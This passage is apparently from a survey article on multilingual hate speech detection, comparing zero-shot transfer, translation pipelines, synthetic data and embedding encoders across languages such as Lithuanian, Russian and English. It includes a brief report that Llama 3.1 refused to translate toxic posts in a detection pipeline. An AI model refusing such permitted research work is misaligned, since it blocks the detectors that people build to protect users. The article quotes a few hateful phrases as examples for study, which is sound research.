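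The team used 70 percent of each language's posts for training and 20 percent for testing. They also drew training sets of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 posts, five times each, and averaged the macro F1 scores. They compared logistic regression on LASER embeddings with fine-tuned mBERT and with a pipeline that translated posts using Google Translate and classified them with a fine-tuned English BERT. They also tested a neural network on MUSE multilingual word vectors, which did worst in almost every case.

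| Language | LASER, 256 posts | mBERT, 256 posts | Translation and BERT, 256 posts | LASER, all posts | mBERT, all posts | Translation and BERT, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 0.589 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.653 | 0.710 | 0.714 |
| French | 0.609 | 0.570 | 0.604 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.660 |
| German | 0.649 | 0.502 | 0.472 | 0.687 | 0.652 | 0.766 |
| Indonesian | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.634 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 0.767 |
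| Italian | 0.735 | 0.703 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Polish | 0.617 | 0.484 | 0.507 | 0.644 | 0.707 | 0.716 |
| Portuguese | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| Spanish | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.724 |

LASER scored highest in all nine languages at every small training set size. In Arabic, which is not in the table, it reached 0.749 with only 128 posts. With all the training posts, LASER scored highest only in Portuguese, by less than 0.001. mBERT was best in Arabic, Indonesian, Italian and Spanish, and English BERT, with translation where needed, was best in the other four. In French, LASER lost its lead even though the full training set has only about 850 posts.

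LASER's early lead came partly from fine-tuned models that had learned almost nothing. A program that never flags a post would have a macro F1 of 0.458 on the English data and 0.484 on the Polish data. With 256 training posts, both fine-tuned models had exactly that score in English, as did mBERT in Polish, so they probably flagged nothing. The team trained them in batches of 16 for at most five passes through the data, which means at most 80 updates with 256 posts and five with 16. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

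Later results on the same Portuguese dataset suggest that fine-tuning can do better. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned XLM-T, the multilingual encoder with extra pretraining on tweets, on 200 posts from this dataset. It averaged 0.67, compared with 0.641 for LASER and 0.575 for mBERT with 256 posts. The test posts were different, so the comparison is approximate.

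Aluru and colleagues also used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word affects a decision, to examine what the detectors had learned. The LASER classifier depended more on hateful keywords than mBERT did. It flagged a post that praised a film for being "so retarded". It missed a Portuguese tweet whose author complained that homosexuality had gone from forbidden to tolerated to normal, and promised to leave before it became compulsory. The word "USER", a placeholder for a removed account name, led to a false alarm on an Indonesian post.

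### What zero-shot transfer with LASER was worth

For the zero-shot tests, the team trained on eight languages and tested on the ninth. The last column of the next table shows roughly how many labelled posts LASER classifiers trained only on the target language needed to reach the same score.

| Target language | LASER, zero-shot | mBERT, zero-shot | Score if nothing is flagged | Target-language posts for the same LASER score |
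|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.686 | 0.534 | 0.385 | about 64 |
| Portuguese | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.406 | more than 256 |
| Indonesian | 0.626 | 0.511 | 0.367 | about 128 |
| English | 0.605 | 0.497 | 0.458 | more than 256 |
| Polish | 0.591 | 0.073 | 0.484 | between 128 and 256 |
| Spanish | 0.541 | 0.268 | 0.400 | about 32 |
| German | 0.470 | 0.544 | 0.471 | none |
| Arabic | 0.465 | 0.644 | 0.441 | fewer than 32 |
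| French | 0.423 | 0.549 | 0.402 | fewer than 16 |

In Portuguese, labels from other languages were therefore as useful as hundreds of Portuguese labels, but they were almost useless in German, Arabic and French, where LASER did little or no better than a program that never flags a post. mBERT did better in those three languages, but in Polish and Spanish its scores were close to those of a program that flags every post.

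Training on related languages does not explain the pattern. The Portuguese classifier could learn from Spanish and Italian posts, but the Spanish classifier could learn from Portuguese and Italian posts and still did much worse. The datasets also differ in their targets, definitions and search terms.

Adding a few target-language posts to the training set hardly changed the LASER scores. With 64 extra Portuguese posts, the score went from 0.6567 to 0.6563. The new posts had little effect because each counted no more than any of the roughly 100,000 posts from other languages. In Spanish, adding posts from the other eight languages lowered the score from 0.615 to 0.544 when the classifier had 256 Spanish training posts, and from 0.700 to 0.571 when it had all of them. Developers with a few hundred labelled posts in the target language should therefore give them extra weight, or at least test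 a classifier trained on them alone.

mBERT made better use of the new labels because the team trained it in two stages, with the target language last. In Italian, 64 posts raised its score from 0.534 to 0.670. The same number of posts without the earlier stage gave 0.583.

Deshpande, Kumar and Farris (2022) had much less success with LASER and logistic regression in *Highly Generalizable Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. They trained on full datasets in 11 languages, and F1 scores, weighted by class size, ranged from 0.50 to 0.70. The MUSE network that had done badly for Aluru and colleagues beat LASER in every language. In Danish, the LASER classifier scored 0.60, while a classifier that never flagged anything would score about 0.82.

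Their text cleaning may be partly to blame. They converted Arabic and Hindi to Latin letters and removed common function words and all words with characters outside the basic Latin set. LASER was trained on ordinary sentences, so this would have made its embeddings less reliable. The result is a stronger reason to leave the text intact than to avoid sentence embeddings.

Embeddings trained on general text may also miss how people use words in hateful posts. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021), in *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings*, collected 30 million English tweets and 10 million each in Spanish and Italian by searching Twitter for hateful terms. They trained word vectors on the tweets in each language and aligned them using a dictionary of hateful words. The nearest English equivalent of the Italian *migranti* was "illegals" in the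 resulting space, rather than "migrants" as in an ordinary multilingual space.

These vectors beat LASER, MUSE and mBERT in most of the zero-shot tests between the three languages. The method needs no hate speech labels but does need millions of tweets, so it would be hard to repeat in a language such as Yoruba.

### MuTox, one classifier for many languages

In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested zero-shot transfer on far more languages, using SONAR embeddings. Annotators labeled short speech recordings for toxicity, 20,000 each in English and Spanish and about 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Toxicity here included profanity and pornographic language as well as hate speech and bullying. The classifier is a feed-forward network with about 600,000 parameters, whose layers take 1,024, 512 and 128 inputs.

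The team trained one classifier on English and Spanish only and another on all 30 languages. The second had between 1,212 and 1,498 training clips for each of the other 28 languages. SONAR accepts speech and text, so the team tested the classifiers on the recordings and on automatic transcripts. The table shows AUC ROC on transcripts from the larger test sets for some of the languages.

| Language | Toxic clips in the test set | Zero-shot | With training in the language |
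|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 173 of 1,476 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Danish | 266 of 1,481 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Bengali | 38 of 1,474 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| German | 362 of 1,486 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Catalan | 43 of 1,213 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Turkish | 107 of 1,480 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Tagalog | 88 of 1,473 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Swahili | 89 of 1,458 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Italian | 197 of 1,385 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.80 |

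Training on more than a thousand labelled clips per language raised the average score by only about two points. On the recordings themselves, the average was 0.77 with zero-shot transfer and 0.79 with local training. Zero-shot transfer therefore lost little, and its scores varied much less than in the LASER experiments.

The labels helped more once the classifiers used a threshold to flag transcripts as toxic. The team set thresholds that gave a precision of about 0.3 in most languages, so roughly seven in ten flags were wrong. At those thresholds, the zero-shot version found 42 percent of the toxic transcripts, and the version trained on all 30 languages found 58 percent.

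Both did better than ETOX, a collection of word lists for 200 languages, which found 35 percent with a precision of 0.17. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that F1 doubled, from 0.19 with the word lists to 0.38 with the classifier. The lists did well on profanity but did poorly on hate speech and threats that used other words.

Some of the scores are imprecise because the test sets contain few toxic clips. The zero-shot Bengali score was 0.88 on a smaller test set with 20 toxic clips and 0.81 on the larger one with 38. The test sets also differ in difficulty. The fully trained classifier scored only 0.75 in English and 0.73 in Spanish, well below its scores in most other languages, even though English and Spanish supplied most of the training data.

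The team had also used ETOX and another toxicity detector to choose many of the clips, so toxic speech that neither detects is probably under-represented. SONAR can produce text embeddings in 200 languages, but the scores above are weak evidence of how well detection works in those with the least data. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language in the test, and its score is among the lowest.

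### Taboo words that do not transfer

Even a perfectly aligned encoder can misclassify text if a phrase is used differently in the target language. In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English, Spanish and Italian tweets, treating hate against immigrants and hate against women separately. The table shows macro F1 scores.

| Test set | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on the two other languages |
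|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, immigrants | 0.777 | 0.590 | 0.706 |
| Spanish, immigrants | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| Italian, women | 0.808 | 0.449 | 0.440 |
| Spanish, women | 0.839 | 0.546 | 0.603 |

Transfer worked fairly well for hate against immigrants and badly for hate against women. Nozza traced much of the difference to swearing. *Porca puttana* literally combines the Italian words for "pig" and "slut", but Italians use it much as English speakers use "bloody hell". This use did not appear in the model's English or Spanish training data, so the model treated the phrase as a literal insult and flagged harmless tweets as misogynous, including one that asked how anyone could break a washing machine.

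The Italian test set has 294 tweets with this phrase or a similar one. The zero-shot model classified nine of them correctly, while the model trained on Italian got 291 right. In Spanish, where *puta* ("whore") can also be an exclamation, the zero-shot model was right on 58 percent of the tweets containing the word, and the Spanish model was right on 82 percent. When Nozza removed such expressions from the data, the score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.662.

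XLM-RoBERTa, a stronger encoder, had the same problem. It scored 0.806 on the tweets about women when trained on Italian and 0.604 when trained on English.

A few labels in the target language recovered much of the lost performance. Nozza added 1 percent of the Italian training data, or 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish posts, which raised the average score from 0.440 to 0.660. For Spanish, adding 29 tweets raised it from 0.603 to 0.702.

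These effects are large partly because researchers collected the tweets by searching for keywords, so 29 percent of the Italian test tweets and 78 percent of the Spanish ones contain the taboo expressions. These expressions would be less common in ordinary tweets and would cause fewer errors. But a platform that relied on zero-shot detection would still delete harmless swearing in some languages and not in others.

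### How many target-language labels are worth buying

Röttger and colleagues measured the value of extra labels more systematically by fine-tuning models on 12 sample sizes between 10 and 2,000 posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, with ten random samples of each size. They first trained some of the XLM-T models on 20,000 English posts. The next table compares models trained without this stage to models first trained on English tweets.

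| Language | 20 posts | 20 posts, English first | 200 posts | 200 posts, English first | 2,000 posts | 2,000 posts, English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

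With 20 posts in the target language, training on English data added 8 to 26 points of macro F1. Most of this advantage was gone by 200 posts, and by 2,000 it had disappeared in every language except Hindi. With large samples, encoders pretrained on a single language were often slightly better than XLM-T.

The team summarised the returns with a regression in which F is the macro F1 and N is the number of target-language posts:

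F = β₀ + β₁ ln(N)

In this model, every doubling of the data adds the same amount, β₁ ln(2). Going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels would help as much as going from 10 to 20, but would take a hundred times as many new labels. Each doubling added 5.5 points for the Spanish encoder without English training and 2.5 points for XLM-T trained first on deliberately difficult English examples.

Returns fell even faster than the formula implies. Moving from 200 to 2,000 posts is 3.3 doublings, which should have added about 18 points for the Spanish encoder and 15 for the Portuguese one, but the gains were 12 and 6 points.

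Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small set and measuring the result before deciding whether to label more. They also advise collecting posts in several ways, because more posts from one narrow source can make a detector worse elsewhere. They tested every model on Multilingual HateCheck, the suite of short test sentences about seven groups per language. In Arabic, XLM-T trained first on the difficult English examples scored 0.60 after 20 Arabic posts, 0.50 after 200 and 0.31 after 2,000. In Hindi, its score fell from 0.57 to 0.33.

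Both models' scores on ordinary test posts rose, but the models were moving towards never flagging anything as hate speech, which scores 0.23 on these suites. The Arabic training posts came from searches about hatred between Islamic sects, and the Hindi ones from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. Training on more of these posts evidently taught the models to recognise those disputes and ignore other kinds of hate.

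Building a 20-label detector requires labelling more than 20 posts. The experiments also used 300 to 500 labelled posts for development and 1,000 to 2,000 for testing. The samples came from datasets in which 12 to 42 percent of posts were hateful, but 20 posts drawn at random from a social media site would usually contain no hate speech.

*Hate speech classification for Sinhalese and Gujarati* (Qureshi, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) studies a real shortage of labelled data in HASOC 2023, a competition in which teams build detectors from the same data. The organisers supplied 7,500 labelled tweets in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, but only 200 in Gujarati, which has about 50 million native speakers in India. The positive class included both hateful and offensive tweets. The team appended an English machine translation to each tweet and compared LaBSE with XLM-RoBERTa.

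In Sinhala, a fine-tuned LaBSE classified 84.4 percent of the validation tweets correctly, compared with 81 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. Because LaBSE was fine-tuned, this was not a test of frozen embeddings. In Gujarati, LaBSE adapted with SetFit scored 76.7 percent and XLM-RoBERTa scored 73.3 percent. But the Gujarati validation set had only 30 tweets, so LaBSE's lead was one tweet, 23 correct against 22. The Sinhala lead is more credible because that validation set had about 1,125 tweets.

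The team submitted only LaBSE to the final test, where its macro F1 was 0.813 in Sinhala and 0.780 in Gujarati. The Gujarati score is impressive for 200 labels, although nobody tested how much of it came from the English translations. The detectors made the familiar errors of flagging harmless tweets that contained terms associated with hate and missing hateful tweets that contained none.

### Choosing which languages to learn from

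English may not be the best source of labels, though it is the usual one because it has the most. *When Does Hate Transfer?* fine-tuned Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter large language model, on each of 14 languages separately and tested every pairing. The model trained on Urdu had a macro F1 of 85 in Hindi, the same as the model trained on Hindi. The model trained on Indonesian scored 79 in Persian, one point below the model trained on Persian. The model trained on English scored 78 in French, compared with 94 for the model trained on French. The weakest pairs did far worse. For example, the model trained on Chinese scored 38 in Arabic.

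Similarity in grammar and structure predicted transfer best, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Overlap in the years of data collection had a correlation of 0.35, and differences in dataset size mattered less. None of these factors explains why Indonesian helps so much with Persian. The researchers suggest that shared cultural cues and ways of communicating may contribute, but did not measure this.

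They also combined languages, either all 14 or groups that had transferred well to each other. The table shows some of the macro F1 scores.

| Test language | Trained on it alone | All 14 languages, all posts | All 14 languages, equal shares | Group of languages that transfer well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
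| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Training on all the data together helped the large European languages but harmed those with less data, much as it had harmed the Spanish LASER classifier. Training on selected groups never lowered a score and raised scores by 2.9 points on average. This average is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the groups using scores on the same test sets. Two smaller models from Google's Gemma family showed the same overall pattern.

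Detection of explicit hate transferred between languages much better than detection of indirect hate. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that told members of a "filthy race" to die. Models trained on Spanish missed Chinese posts that attacked women through historical allusions, and models trained on Urdu missed Bengali sarcasm. Labels in the target language are therefore most valuable for posts that require local knowledge to understand, which are also the hardest to find by keyword.

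### Translating posts into English

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, compares English detectors run on translated posts with detectors that process the original text. It covers 17 languages, using ten existing datasets of toxic or hateful posts. The experiments use four translation systems, including GPT-4o and the specialised translation model NLLB, and measure detection performance by AUC ROC.

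In 13 of 16 languages, translation did better than detectors trained on other kinds of data, which is the usual situation when a language has no suitable labels. It also did better in three of the seven languages that had a detector trained on the same dataset. These counts somewhat favour translation, because the researchers picked the best pipeline for each language by its test score and had more translation pipelines to choose from. When they used the same multilingual detector with and without translation, it still scored higher with translation in 12 of the 16 languages.

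But translation helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, so it may widen the gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages even if it raises scores overall. Translation can also lose the informal or abusive sense of a word. Translating *porca puttana* literally, for example, would turn a harmless exclamation into an apparent insult before it reached the English detector.

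Another problem is that Llama 3.1, one of the translation systems, sometimes refused to translate toxic posts because of its safety training, and these are the posts the detector is meant to find. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. It also raised AUC ROC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more data, but could lower accuracy in low-resource languages.

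### Synthetic training posts

Developers can also ask a large language model to write labelled examples. This could provide thousands of posts at little cost and spare annotators from reading so much abuse. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes hate speech from the viewpoints of different invented people, so that the posts vary more. The researchers conclude that such data can be used to test and train detectors.

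The evidence on low-resource languages comes mainly from other tasks. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, generated training data in 11 languages for three tasks. The best results came from showing the model real examples in the target language and having it revise its own output. In some settings, classifiers trained on this data came within 5 percent of those trained on real data. *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic Italian text detected non-inclusive language better than other models, on both real and synthetic test data. Italian is well represented in language models, though, so the result may not hold for a language such as Tigrinya.

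*Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) reports that, in 11 languages, a small amount of human-labelled data gave far better results at finding names than much larger amounts of synthetic data. Transfer from a related language was also hard to beat.

Generating useful synthetic data is probably harder for hate speech than for names. A model that has seen little abuse in a language can't supply that language's current slurs, coded terms and harmless swear words, and it may refuse to write hateful posts. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* concludes that transfer depends on how well the training data reflects real usage in both languages. Synthetic posts would also have to work better than a small set of real ones, since 25 real tweets were enough to raise Nozza's Italian score by 22 points.

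## Current embedding models on Lithuanian, Russian and English

Developers who have thousands of labelled posts in the target language can train an embedding classifier on those posts alone. Their main choice is then which encoder to use. Vaičiukynas and colleagues compared recent encoders in this way in Lithuanian, Russian and English. They posted a preprint in April 2026 and published the study in a journal in May, after several changes:

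| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian comments | 12,054 | 14,687 |
| Subjects in the Lithuanian corpus | 5 | 6 |
| Hateful share of the Lithuanian corpus | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| Encoder found only in this version | potion | qwen |
| Length of compressed embeddings | 64 numbers | 32 numbers |

### Three datasets, three tasks

LtHate, the Lithuanian corpus, contains comments from news portals and social networks, dating from 2010 to 2014 and from 2021 to 2024. The team gathered neutral and hateful comments on each subject and graded the hateful ones from 1 (contempt) to 4 (outright incitement to violence). The journal version adds 2,633 comments about institutions, most of them neutral, and leaves the counts for the other subjects unchanged.

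| Subject | Neutral | Hateful | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 1,858 | 2,516 | 58% |
| Ethnicity, nationality and race | 2,143 | 1,796 | 46% |
| Institutions (journal version only) | 1,888 | 745 | 28% |
| Religion | 966 | 837 | 46% |
| Gender and sexual orientation | 177 | 865 | 83% |
| Country and state | 433 | 463 | 52% |

For the experiments, the team merged the four levels of severity into a single hateful class, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the detectors missed mostly expressions of contempt or also calls for violence, which a platform would most want to catch. Butkienė, Dambrauskas and colleagues (2025) published 3,514 comments from the corpus's ethnicity, nationality and race category as *Lithuanian Hate Speech Corpus v.1*. Other researchers would need the comments from the remaining categories to repeat the full experiment.

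RuToxic, the Russian dataset, comes from *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* by Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), a study of how to rewrite rude messages politely. They combined two public collections of comments from the social networks Odnoklassniki and Pikabu, 163,187 comments in all. One collection already had a single toxic label. In the other, they merged insults, threats and obscenity into the toxic class, which makes up 19.2 percent of the combined dataset. They found no information on how the original annotators had worked. None of the merged categories is hate against a group. One Russian comment that Vaičiukynas and colleagues print as an example of hate speech reads more like an insult, mocking "sofa stallions" who have never lifted anything heavier than a newspaper.

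The English dataset, EnSuperset, is the *English Hate Speech Superset*, which merges the public English hate speech datasets that its compilers could find in April 2024. It draws on 22 papers, with posts from sources such as Twitter, Fox News, Gab, Parler and a white supremacist forum. Two of the datasets include posts that people wrote to fool a detector. The compilers reduced all the label schemes to "hateful" and "not hateful". The dataset's documentation defines the positive label as hate speech only, so Vaičiukynas and colleagues describe it too broadly as "hateful or offensive". They used 360,493 posts. The documentation gives a total of 338,072, but the Hugging Face page of the dataset's maintainer, Tonneau, lists about 360,000.

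### How the team tested the encoders

The journal version covers six frozen encoders: jina (jina-embeddings-v3), e5 (the instruction-tuned multilingual E5), bge (BGE-M3), snow (Snowflake's Arctic Embed 2.0), gemma (Google's EmbeddingGemma) and qwen (Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding). For each encoder and language, the team trained CatBoost, a boosted-decision-tree classifier, on the embeddings.

The study used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides a dataset into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Each round in Lithuanian had about 13,200 comments for training, so the results apply to a language with a fair supply of labelled data. The study did not test smaller samples.

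The team assigned comments to the ten parts at random, so the training and test sets contain comments from the same years and websites. A detector trained on comments from 2014 might do worse on comments from 2024, when people attack different targets in different words, but this test would not measure the decline.

Before embedding the comments, the team removed links and exclamation marks and replaced emojis with their names. They do not mention restoring the accents that many Lithuanians leave out online, as in one hateful comment in the paper that has *uz* instead of *už* ("for"). They also do not mention giving e5 a description of the task or choosing among jina's five task-specific adapters, so both encoders might do better when used as their developers intended.

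The team set the threshold so that the classifier correctly identifies the same share of hateful comments as of neutral ones, which makes accuracy equal to that share. They chose the threshold using the labels of the test comments, which inflates the accuracy figures. The effect should be small, since they adjusted only one number and had thousands of comments.

### The best scores

The table shows the best result for each language in both versions.

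| Language | Version | Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Kappa | AUC ROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | preprint | jina | 80.96 | 0.618 | 0.887 | 0.895 |
| Lithuanian | journal | jina | 78.80 | 0.576 | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| Russian | preprint | e5 | 92.19 | 0.770 | 0.978 | 0.931 |
| Russian | journal | e5 | 92.20 | 0.771 | 0.978 | 0.931 |
| English | preprint | e5, compressed to 64 numbers | 77.21 | 0.485 | 0.859 | 0.705 |
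| English | journal | e5 | 76.89 | 0.479 | 0.855 | 0.698 |

The Russian and English scores hardly changed because the data stayed the same. Lithuanian accuracy fell by about two points when the team added comments about institutions. If accuracy on the other five subjects stayed at 80.96 percent, it was only about 69 percent on institutions. Labeling every comment about institutions neutral would have been 72 percent accurate. Attacks on institutions may be hard to classify because they resemble ordinary criticism. Annotators might disagree, for example, about whether "The tax office is a nest of thieves" is hate speech or a taxpayer's angry complaint.

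With this choice of threshold, precision depends only on the accuracy a and the prevalence π:

precision = πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a))

The next table applies the formula to the journal results and compares average precision with the prevalence π, which is the average precision expected by chance. The last column shows each detector's improvement over chance as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement, calculated as (average precision − π) / (1 − π).

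| Language | Prevalence | Precision | Average precision | Multiple of chance | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.492 | 0.78 | 0.862 | 1.8 | 73% |
| Russian | 0.192 | 0.74 | 0.931 | 4.8 | 91% |
| English | 0.270 | 0.55 | 0.698 | 2.6 | 59% |

In English, 45 percent of the flagged posts are labeled not hateful. The Lithuanian detector's precision is much higher, mainly because nearly half of its test comments are hateful. If only 27 percent were hateful, as in English, and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 0.78 to 0.58. The Russian detector makes far fewer errors than the Lithuanian one but has lower precision because a smaller share of its test data is hateful.

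### Does the subject give the label away?

The broad subject of a comment explains little of how well CatBoost with jina performs. A classifier can score well without recognising hate if some subjects are mostly hateful. In LtHate, flagging every comment about gender and sexual orientation would be right 83 percent of the time. But choosing the more common label for each subject would be right for just 57.7 percent of comments in the preprint's corpus and 60.2 percent in the journal's. On the larger corpus, this method would have a kappa of 0.20 and an AUC ROC of 0.64, compared with 0.58 and 0.87 for CatBoost with jina.

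Narrower differences in content could still help a classifier. According to Butkienė and colleagues, the neutral comments in the ethnicity category include general comments as well as ones that mention a nationality neutrally or positively. A classifier could recognise many of the general comments as neutral just because they mention no group. It could also learn the typical style of a website or period if the hateful and neutral comments come from different sources. The paper does not include scores for each subject and source, which would help show how much these shortcuts matter.

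### Training on hateful comments alone

HBOS, the histogram-based detector, was also trained on hateful comments alone to test whether they form a compact region among the embeddings.

In Lithuanian, the best HBOS detector was 63.6 percent accurate in the preprint and 63.2 percent in the journal version, both with jina. The other five encoders in the journal version scored between 53.1 and 59.7 percent, below the 60.2 percent achievable from a comment's subject alone. The best English result was 66.7 percent, with gemma. Hateful comments evidently do not occupy a separate region of the embedding space in these two datasets. In LtHate, many neutral comments share a subject with the hateful ones, so their embeddings probably overlap.

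HBOS did much better in Russian, with an accuracy of 80.9 percent and an AUC ROC of 0.890 using e5. That AUC ROC is higher than CatBoost's best in Lithuanian or English, even though HBOS never trained on neutral Russian comments. CatBoost still outperformed HBOS in Russian, and the team recommends labelling both classes wherever possible.

### Why the scores do not rank the languages by difficulty

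English has the lowest scores even though it has more than twice as many labelled posts as Russian and about 25 times as many as Lithuanian. Encoders are also usually trained on more text in English than in any other language. A shortage of labelled posts or of training text therefore cannot explain the ranking of the three languages.

Vaičiukynas and colleagues attribute the low English score to the variety of datasets in EnSuperset. This is plausible, because the original annotators worked with different definitions of hate speech, so two very similar posts can have opposite labels. A classifier that classifies them the same way will get one wrong. The posts written to fool detectors probably lower the score as well.

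The paper suggests that the Russian scores are high because current encoders represent toxic Russian particularly well. The Russian task may also be easier, because the toxic comments in RuToxic include obscene ones, which a classifier can often recognise from single words without identifying who is attacking whom. The strong HBOS result fits this second explanation, since it suggests that toxic Russian comments resemble each other more than hateful Lithuanian or English comments do.

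For Lithuanian, the team points to the small corpus and the difficulty of modelling a new corpus in a low-resource language. They could have tested the effect of size by training the Russian and English classifiers on random samples that matched LtHate in size and share of positive comments. Without that test, it is unclear how much further labelling would help. Lithuanian scores slightly higher than English on AUC ROC, which does not depend on prevalence, so the results do not show a disadvantage specific to Lithuanian.

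### Which encoder did best

The order of the encoders also changes between languages. The table gives AUC ROC for CatBoost on uncompressed embeddings in the journal version.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Lithuanian | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jina | 572 | 0.868 | 0.972 | 0.837 |
| bge | 569 | 0.859 | 0.969 | 0.828 |
| e5 | 560 | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.855 |
| snow | 568 | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.842 |
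| qwen | 595 | 0.818 | 0.950 | 0.819 |
| gemma | 308 | 0.811 | 0.961 | 0.848 |

To check whether these differences could be due to chance, the team ranked the encoders from first to sixth in each of the ten rounds of cross-validation. The Friedman test showed that the encoders' results differed in all three languages. The team then compared pairs of encoders with the Nemenyi test, in which two encoders differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks exceeds

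CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The critical difference CD is about 2.4 places, with k = 6 encoders, N = 10 rounds and q = 2.85 at the 5 percent significance level. By this test, jina, bge, e5 and snow do not differ significantly in Lithuanian. The leading groups are e5, jina and snow in Russian, and e5, gemma and snow in English.

The test is strict, so encoders in the same group may not be equally good. If one encoder came first in all ten rounds and another came second in all ten, their average ranks would differ by only one place, and the difference would not be significant. The difference between snow and qwen in Lithuanian is also not significant, although their AUC ROC scores are 0.854 and 0.818.

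Of the six, e5 is the safest choice for these languages. It leads in Russian and English and is only 0.010 behind jina in Lithuanian. Snow is also in the leading group in all three languages but never comes first.

Gemma's position changes most, from second in English to last in Lithuanian. In the preprint, it even fell slightly behind potion, the much smaller static model. Vaičiukynas and colleagues report the following accuracies for CatBoost:

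| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Numbers per comment | Lithuanian (%) | Russian (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion | 128 | 256 | 75.13 | 85.41 | 70.14 |
| gemma | 308 | 768 | 74.37 | 89.41 | 76.37 |

Potion classified about 92 more of the 12,054 Lithuanian comments correctly than gemma did, which is too small a difference to show that potion is better. But gemma is four points ahead in Russian and six in English, so gemma's advantage did not carry over to Lithuanian. According to the journal version, the team dropped potion because it had the lowest accuracy. That was true in Russian and English, but in Lithuanian gemma's accuracy was lower.

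The team notes that jina's developers fine-tuned it on 30 languages, including Latvian, a close relative of Lithuanian. This may have helped, but jina's lead over bge, e5 and snow is small and not statistically significant. All four build on XLM-RoBERTa, whose pretraining included Lithuanian, while gemma and qwen build on large language models. The four may simply have handled Lithuanian better even before fine-tuning.

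The team also concludes that embeddings from encoder models consistently outperform those from qwen, which is a decoder model, like most text generators. Gemma is an exception in Lithuanian, where its AUC ROC is slightly lower than qwen's. Because qwen is the only decoder in the comparison, its weaker results could be due to either its design or its training data.

General benchmarks would not have predicted these rankings. According to Vaičiukynas and colleagues, gemma does well on MMTEB, a multilingual benchmark for embedding models that includes Lithuanian. MMTEB covers many tasks, such as search and grouping texts by topic, so a model can score well overall and still do poorly on hate speech in one language. Developers can run a more relevant test by embedding their own labelled posts with several encoders and training a small classifier on each set of embeddings.

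### The cost of compression

Compressing the embeddings with PCA cost CatBoost little accuracy. The next table shows the average loss for the five encoders in both versions.

| Language | Loss with 64 numbers, preprint (points) | Loss with 32 numbers, journal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| English | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Halving the compressed embeddings from 64 to 32 numbers roughly doubled the performance loss in Lithuanian and Russian, although part of the Lithuanian change may come from the larger corpus. A million embeddings of 32 numbers take up 128 megabytes, so the storage saving could justify the loss on a large platform. With 64 numbers, gemma, snow and e5 gained up to 0.3 points in English.

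HBOS usually lost more performance than CatBoost. Its AUC ROC in English with gemma fell from 0.731 to 0.586 when PCA reduced the embeddings to 32 numbers. Unlike CatBoost, HBOS cannot use the labels to find the differences that remain after compression. The team did not compare PCA with keeping only the first 32 or 64 numbers of a jina embedding, which jina's training makes possible.

### Fine-tuned models in Lithuanian and Russian

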